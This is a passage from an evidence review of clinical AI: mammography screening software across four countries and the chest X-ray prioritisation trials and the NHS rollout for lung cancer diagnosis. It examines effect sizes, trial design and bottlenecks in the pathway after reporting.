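The number of readers does not explain the whole difference between America in the 2000s and Sweden in the 2020s, because the software also improved greatly in that time. Comparing each generation of software under both staffing rules helps separate the two effects.

| | Older computer-aided detection | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | United States: no more cancers found, no readings saved | South Korea: 14% more cancers found, no readings saved |
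| Two readers | England: equally many cancers found with half the readings | Sweden: 29% more cancers found with 44% fewer readings |

The Korean result comes from the AI-STREAM study, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviewed in September 2026. Korea's national programme uses one reader. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and the recall rate did not change significantly. That is one extra cancer for about every 1,450 women. The older software never produced such a gain in American practice.

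In the table, the savings in readings depend on whether a programme's staffing rule requires one reader or two, whichever generation of software it uses. Programmes found more cancers only with the newer software. A single-reader clinic can therefore expect good AI to find more cancers, but not to relieve a shortage of radiologists.

The evidence from these five studies in four countries is weaker than the table suggests. The English women had film mammograms. Sweden recalls about 2% of women and the American facilities about 9%, so they have different amounts of room for improvement. Neither the American studies nor the Korean one was randomised. The reviewers pooled AI-STREAM with MASAI and a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two readers, and found an average increase of 13% in cancers detected. They advise against using that figure because the three studies addressed different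 questions.

De Vries and colleagues note that some US clinics now use AI. Until trials there have published results on cancers, recalls and reading time, the Korean results are probably a better guide for an American clinic than the Swedish ones.

The newer software is also still changing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of Transpara on past Norwegian mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a later version gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, the share of these cancers whose mammograms only one radiologist reads would fall from about one in eight to one in 15. The later version did no better on interval cancers. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of them.

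### Radiologists want local tests

Radiologists seem well aware that results from elsewhere may not apply to their own hospital. Goh, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, surveyed 17 radiologists in Singapore who had each read at least 500 mammograms with AI. On a scale of 0 to 10, they rated their confidence in AI at 9.3 if someone had tested it on local data and at 5.8 if they had only the vendor's analysis. The gap is large, although the exact figures mean little because all 17 worked in one department and more than half were junior residents.

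Only seven of the 17 radiologists agreed that AI reduces workload. Singapore has double reading, like Sweden, but these radiologists used AI alongside their own reading and not in place of anyone's, which leaves the number of readings at 2,000. In separate interviews, one radiologist described feeling "obliged to investigate more" when the AI flagged a mammogram that had seemed normal.

A local test can show how many women would fall into each risk group, as well as whether the software is accurate. The reduction in readings depends directly on the size of those groups. MASAI's developers had set the scores so that about 10% of women would get a 10, and in the trial 7.2% did. All of the trial's mammograms came from one make of machine, and a different machine or a software upgrade can shift the scores. If 30% of a programme's women got a 10, the reduction in readings would drop from 46% to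 35%, and the department would need more radiologists than it had planned for.

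## Chest X-ray AI in England: a randomised trial and a national rollout

Like the Swedish breast screening trial, the English trial LungIMPACT used random assignment. It tested software that prioritises chest X-rays, and its results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. By then, a national programme had begun installing similar software in 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals.

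### The LungIMPACT trial

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran at five trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. It covered adults whose general practitioner (GP) had sent them for a chest X-ray, often the first test for possible lung cancer. The software, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, looks for 29 kinds of finding. On randomly chosen weekdays at each trust, it sent an alert to the worklist for every X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report those first. On the other weekdays it sent no alerts.

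The software analysed the X-rays on all days, and whoever wrote the report could see its marks. The trial therefore compared AI with and without worklist reordering, and no group went without AI. The researchers analysed 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 people, with more than half of the X-rays coming from Leicester's hospitals.

| Median time from X-ray to | Number of people | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
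|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 86,892 | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 2,499 | 15 days | 14 days |
| Any later CT | 13,347 | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT, if within 14 days | 2,766 | 8 days | 8 days |
| CT, if the X-ray report asked for one | 1,000 | 7 days | 6 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 558 | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 400 | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time is statistically significant. Prioritisation also made no significant difference to how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis.

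The 13 hours may slightly overstate how much faster reports became, because X-rays from days with and without alerts presumably waited in the same worklists. With a typical wait of two days, a patient flagged on Tuesday could overtake someone who had an X-ray on Monday, when there were no alerts, and so lengthen the comparison group's wait. The effect was probably small, since that group's wait of 47 hours is close to the national median of two days for X-rays that GPs order.

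The researchers had calculated that they needed 265 patients with lung cancer in each group to detect a ten-day reduction in time to diagnosis, and they had 269 and 289. The confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or roughly eight days shorter to seven days longer. This result makes a ten-day improvement very unlikely but doesn't rule out one of a few days.

Even a gain of a few days in time to diagnosis would be hard to explain by faster reporting alone. The typical report took two days, so an instant one would bring the diagnosis forward by only two days unless it also sped up a later step. Prioritisation saved 13 hours, about 1% of the 46 days.

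### Why CT seems to come after diagnosis

The median time to CT was longer than the median time to diagnosis, even though doctors normally diagnose lung cancer after a CT scan, because the two medians cover different people. The median time to CT includes all 13,347 people who had a CT at any point after the X-ray, many of them for unrelated reasons, such as a later visit to an emergency department. The median time to diagnosis includes only the 558 people with lung cancer, most of whom had their CT much sooner.

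Counting every later scan could hide a benefit, because a faster X-ray report can't affect a scan unrelated to the X-ray. So the researchers also looked separately at scans within 14 days and at those that the X-ray report had asked for. They found no significant difference in either analysis.

The researchers checked the records by hand and found that no CT done more than 14 days after the trial X-ray had resulted from it. That seems a little doubtful, because a quarter of the patients with lung cancer whose X-ray both the AI and the human reader had classed as abnormal waited at least 21 days for a CT. Some of those scans may well have been late responses to the X-ray.

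### Where the remaining delay lay

The researchers also compared the 558 patients with lung cancer by whether the AI and the human reader had classed their X-rays as normal or abnormal. "Abnormal" here means any finding, including one unrelated to cancer.

| Human report | AI result | Patients | Median time to CT | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 8 days | 38 days |
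| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 15 days | 50 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 46 days | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 72 days | 177 days |

For the 450 patients in the largest group, the median time was about two days to the X-ray report, 8 days to the CT and 38 days to the diagnosis. Roughly 30 of the 38 days came after the CT, although subtracting medians gives only an estimate. During that time patients wait for a clinic appointment, often for a biopsy, and for a meeting at which specialists from several fields discuss their case. In a statement from UCLH (2026), which led the trial, the radiographer Nick Woznitza also says that the bottleneck comes after the reporting.

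Waits for CT were also far longer than England's national lung cancer pathway allows. The pathway requires a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and preferably on the same day. In the whole trial, only 172 people had a same-day CT, 88 on days with prioritisation and 84 on days without. Only 477 had one within 72 hours, again split almost evenly. Nationally, the median wait for a chest CT was 15 days in April 2025, and alerting radiologists sooner does not make more scanners available.

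This may explain why the English staff whom Stavropoulou and colleagues interviewed generally thought well of prioritisation. Urgent X-rays reach radiologists sooner, but radiologists rarely see how long a patient then waits for a clinic appointment.

Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should install chest X-ray AI without worklist prioritisation for patients like these. They expect the same result with other products, and the trial's results support this. The software called 503 (90%) of the 558 cancer patients' X-rays abnormal, so a more accurate tool would have moved only a few more of them to the front of the queue. The conclusion applies less well to hospitals where reports take weeks.

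### Immediate reports by radiographers

An earlier trial without AI, by some of the same researchers, had suggested that faster reporting had a much larger effect. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned half-day sessions at Homerton University Hospital in London to immediate or standard reporting. A reporting radiographer read each GP patient's X-ray before the patient left in the immediate sessions, and within 24 hours in the standard ones.

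The trial covered 8,682 X-rays in 2017 and 2018, and 49 of the patients were diagnosed with lung cancer. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without it.

Faster reporting alone can't explain a month's difference, because the median report in the comparison group took only an hour. But by then many patients had presumably gone home. In the immediate group, the radiographer could request a CT on the spot, and the hospital offered a same-day scan to everyone whose X-ray looked suspicious. In the comparison group, somebody had to contact the patient and book an appointment.

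How much time this saves is uncertain. The average times to diagnosis were 47 and 82 days, but given the reported spread, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 70 days. The researchers had planned to measure time to treatment but switched to time to diagnosis because its date is easier to define. A neighbouring hospital with ordinary reporting had the same median as the comparison group, 63 days, which is reassuring, though it had only 11 cancer cases.

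The LungIMPACT figures are another reason to doubt that same-day CT would always save a month. For patients with lung cancer whose X-ray both the AI and the human reader flagged as abnormal, the median time to CT was 8 days. Scanning them on the first day would directly save the typical patient about a week. Homerton's patients may have waited longer for CT, or an early scan may also have sped up the steps after it. The researchers did not report the time to CT for each group, so it is hard to tell which happened.

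### Grampian's AI, extra staff and CT slots

The health service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, introduced AI software (Annalise Enterprise CXR) and faster access to CT together in May 2023. The Scottish Health Technologies Group assessed the first 12 months in *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinician review of chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2025). Radiologists agreed to report flagged X-rays urgently, a new administrator phoned patients to arrange scans, and the service reserved 20 CT slots a week for people with suspected cancer.

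Patients with lung cancer had their CT six days sooner after the X-ray report than patients in 2019, a statistically significant difference. The average time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days, and the share of patients with treatable cancer rose from 41% to 53%, but either change could be due to chance. The assessment compared only 68 patients with 113. (It gives the 2019 count of treatable cancers as 65 out of 110, which would be 59%. The reported percentage and p-value both fit 45.)

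SHTG rightly does not attribute these improvements to the AI. The service reserved 20 slots for urgent scans and did fewer than four a week on average, so a patient who needed one could nearly always have it soon. Reserved slots would shorten the wait whether a radiologist or the AI had first flagged the problem.

The comparison probably also makes the new service look better than it was. The later group includes only patients whose X-ray the AI had flagged, and the AI missed 18% of the cancers. In LungIMPACT, patients whose X-ray looked normal to both the AI and the human reader waited longest for a diagnosis. Grampian's later group excluded such patients, but its 2019 group apparently did not.

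Grampian's decision threshold depended on the number of staff. Two radiologists worked with the manufacturer to set it so that the department could report every flagged X-ray urgently and scan the patients who needed it. At that setting, the software caught 82% of the cancers, its specificity was 91%, and about 1% of flagged patients had lung cancer. With more radiologists, the department could have handled more false alarms, so it could have chosen a lower threshold and caught more cancers with the same software.

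Woznitza and colleagues put the extra cost of Grampian's new arrangement at £3.59 per X-ray. They also cite Storey and colleagues' before-and-after comparison at a single trust, where the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 to 3.6 days. That trust had extensively reorganised its service too.

### RADICAL in Glasgow

The RADICAL study in Glasgow used qXR at nine hospitals. The hospitals switched it on in three groups, two months apart, so those still waiting served as a comparison for those that had started. With this design, a citywide change is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of qXR than in a simple before-and-after comparison.

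*The RADICAL Study* (University of Glasgow) reports that the software has evaluated 87,000 X-rays, but lists four of its six papers as still being written and gives no result for time to CT. The findings published so far come from interviews. For *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff before the hospitals introduced the software and 14 of them again afterwards, and held group discussions with eight patients.

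Staff thought that patients with suspected cancer were now getting a CT within days. One patient with lung cancer said they had a scan within three or four days and treatment within three weeks. A radiologist recalled that before the study, suspicious X-rays could go unread for a couple of weeks. If that was common, prioritisation could save far more time in Glasgow than at the five English trusts.

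But Glasgow had also changed what happened after the report. Previously, the hospital sent the result to the GP, who told the patient and requested a CT. Under the new system, hospital administrators could phone patients directly. One administrator thought these calls were outside the team's role. Another, who had contacted about 20 patients, remembered only one with questions that needed a clinician. At first, some patients rang back in alarm, but fewer did so after the health board reminded GPs to warn people that they might need a scan at short notice.

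Three of the radiologists who regularly report chest X-rays said the AI slowed them down. One estimated reporting 1,400 a week instead of 1,500 because they had to check the AI's marks, which were usually insignificant. Another was frustrated that the software couldn't use earlier X-rays, which most of the patients had.

According to a registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung*, the study's main measure is the time until someone decides whether the patient needs a CT. A good result on that measure wouldn't show that patients had their scans sooner. In LungIMPACT, patients did not have their scans sooner even though the reports arrived faster.

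| Study | What changed | What its result can show about AI |
|---|---|---|
| LungIMPACT | AI alerts reordered the worklist | The effect of prioritisation, but not of the AI's marks, which both groups had |
| Homerton | Immediate reports and same-day CT, without AI | Nothing about AI, but what faster access to CT might achieve |
| Grampian | AI, urgent reporting, an administrator and CT slots | Only the combined effect, compared with 2019 |
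| RADICAL | AI and direct calls to patients | Only the combined effect, with a better comparison |

### A programme for 66 trusts

In June 2023, NHS England announced a £21 million fund for AI that analyses chest X-rays and chest CT scans, or about £320,000 for each of the 66 trusts. That year, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, looked for studies of such software in GP patients with suspected lung cancer and found none that met its criteria. According to SHTG, NICE recommended that the NHS use the software only for research and evaluation.

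Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, evaluated the start of the programme between February and November 2024. They held 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings, training sessions and safety reviews, and analysed 166 documents. They covered 10 of the 11 regional networks of trusts that were buying the software, and looked more closely at six trusts in three of those networks.

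Nine networks chose software for X-rays and one chose software for CT. Eight wanted it to prioritise patients, which mattered most to trusts with long waiting lists. Five wanted it to check the position of feeding or breathing tubes, a priority for trusts that had had many incidents with misplaced tubes. Three wanted it to find fractures in people with cancer. The eight networks chose prioritisation at least a year before the LungIMPACT results appeared. Those results don't affect the case for checking tubes, because a misplaced tube becomes dangerous within hours.

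NHS England expected contracts by November 2023 and working software by December. The three networks the researchers studied closely signed theirs in March, May and September 2024, four to ten months late. Their first trusts began using the software on patients two to six months after signing. Across the programme, the first trusts began using it in April 2024, and 24 of the 66 had started by November.

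### What each site had to do

The networks ran the purchasing. Panels of radiologists, radiographers, managers and IT staff wrote specifications and scored the bids, with quality counting for 40 to 80% and price for 20 to 50%. Several networks then had to deal with rejected suppliers who questioned the decision. Staff found that the software couldn't always do in their own hospitals what suppliers had shown in sales presentations.

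After a network signed, each trust had to approve the software itself. Staff wrote procedures for using the AI in different circumstances and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Local officers responsible for clinical safety and patient data then had to agree. Interviewees found it hard to work out who was responsible for what. Trusts also differed in their care pathways and computer systems, so staff had to adapt the documents for each one.

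The software also had to exchange data with the PACS and the radiology information system, which manages appointments and reports. Staff ran selected scans through the connection to check that the results came back correctly. In one network, all the trusts used the same PACS, which reportedly made this easier. Elsewhere, technicians had to repeat much of the work at each trust. Some trusts first ran the AI in "shadow mode", in which it analysed current images but its results were not used in decisions.

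Sites also had to choose thresholds. Ramsay and colleagues expect trusts to adjust these in the early months to control how many patients they send for CT, much as Grampian did. The number of X-rays flagged as suspicious may then change because staff moved the threshold, which makes it harder to judge whether the AI is finding more cancer.

Suppliers or project leads usually trained a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. Staff learned to read the X-ray before looking at the AI's result. Trusts recorded who had completed the training, and some allowed only those people to open the AI results. Some staff still didn't feel confident after the training and wanted more practice on real cases.

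NHS England asked every trust for figures on its service from before the AI was introduced, and again after 3, 6 and 12 months. Eight of the 11 networks had submitted the first set, but with gaps, especially in the cancer data. Radiology systems record reporting times, but trusts have to link those records to a cancer registry to find out whether a patient had cancer and at what stage. Some trusts couldn't link the records, and some had no analyst for the work.

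Clinicians did much of this work on top of their usual jobs. Trusts with a dedicated project manager found that person invaluable. Difficulties also arose outside the national programme. LungIMPACT was meant to include eight trusts, but three dropped out, mainly for logistical reasons (Clarke and Ndwandwe, 2025, *Health Economic Analysis Plan*).

### Measuring the programme's effect

The software arrived so late that the researchers could study hardly anyone using it. Staff expected quicker reports, less pressure and an extra safety net, but most had not yet worked with the AI. The researchers may also have recruited the more enthusiastic sites.

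Other changes will make the programme's effect hard to isolate even with good data. Some networks reorganised their reporting services, standardised their reporting codes or moved data collection to the cloud at about the same time. In some places, backlogs and reporting times had begun to improve before the AI came into use. The national lung cancer screening programme was also expanding, and it may find some cancers before a GP orders an X-ray.

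Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics (Phase 2)*, planned a second phase for 2025 to address some of these gaps. It would include interviews with up to 18 patients and carers and 32 staff at three trusts, and shorter studies of up to nine more. It would also compare these hospitals with others that don't use the AI, and use mathematical models to study effects that the hospitals' own data can't show. Trusts were not randomly assigned to get the software, so the second phase can describe its use much better than it can prove a benefit.

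### Could detection support or same-day CT still help?

LungIMPACT changed only the order of the worklist, so AI might still help in other ways, such as by pointing out cancers that radiologists overlook or selecting patients for a same-day CT. The researchers partly agree, and in the UCLH statement they call for a redesigned pathway in which an AI alert would trigger the CT booking, clinical review and referral before the patient leaves.

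The best argument for using AI to help readers detect abnormalities comes from the 53 patients with cancer whose X-rays the AI classified as abnormal and the human reader classified as normal. They typically waited 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients when both classified the X-ray as abnormal. If all 53 had been diagnosed 68 days sooner, the average wait for all 558 patients would have fallen by about six days, far more than faster reporting could achieve.

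That is an upper limit, however, because the AI may have flagged some of the 53 for something unrelated, such as an enlarged heart. The readers could also see the AI's marks on the screen, so the figure reflects reading with detection support. Woznitza and colleagues have so far identified only a few definite reader errors, but they have not finished analysing the cases.

Following up more of the AI's marks would also increase demand for CT scans. The AI's results differed from the report on at least one finding in 30% of the X-rays, and experts reviewed 26,505 of these cases. On 5,783 X-rays, the AI marked a nodule where the experts saw none. Sending all these patients for a CT could have roughly tripled the number of scans within 14 days, when waits for a CT were already too long.

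The experts recommended action in 4,994 (19%) of the reviewed cases, usually follow-up by the GP. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 6,750, which seems to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

Samsung's nodule detector did no better in a British study that SHTG describes. It found 61% of the 92 lung cancers in 5,722 past X-rays of GP patients and raised about 17 false alarms for each cancer it found.

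LungIMPACT can't show whether detection support is worthwhile, because both groups had it. The researchers argue that comparing AI with no AI would probably not have shown a meaningful difference in time to CT either, but their trial offers little evidence for that. Clarke and Ndwandwe plan to make AI versus no AI the main comparison in the trial's economic analysis, but they will have to estimate it with a model.

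Same-day CT has better support, but the evidence comes from Homerton, where radiographers read every X-ray and there was no AI. Software could reduce the number they read straight away. At Grampian's threshold, a hospital that takes 50 GP X-rays a day would keep only four or five patients waiting for an immediate report, but nearly one in five patients with lung cancer would go home without one. At Homerton, the radiographers and radiologists recognised the X-ray as abnormal or referred the patient urgently for 48 of the 49 patients with cancer. A hospital with enough reporting radiographers has little reason to accept the AI's lower sensitivity, but one with very few might still do better with the AI than it does now.

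Researchers could find out by offering same-day CT to both groups in a trial and using AI to select patients for immediate reading in only one group. Participating hospitals would need spare CT slots, which Grampian had and the five English trusts mostly seem to have lacked.
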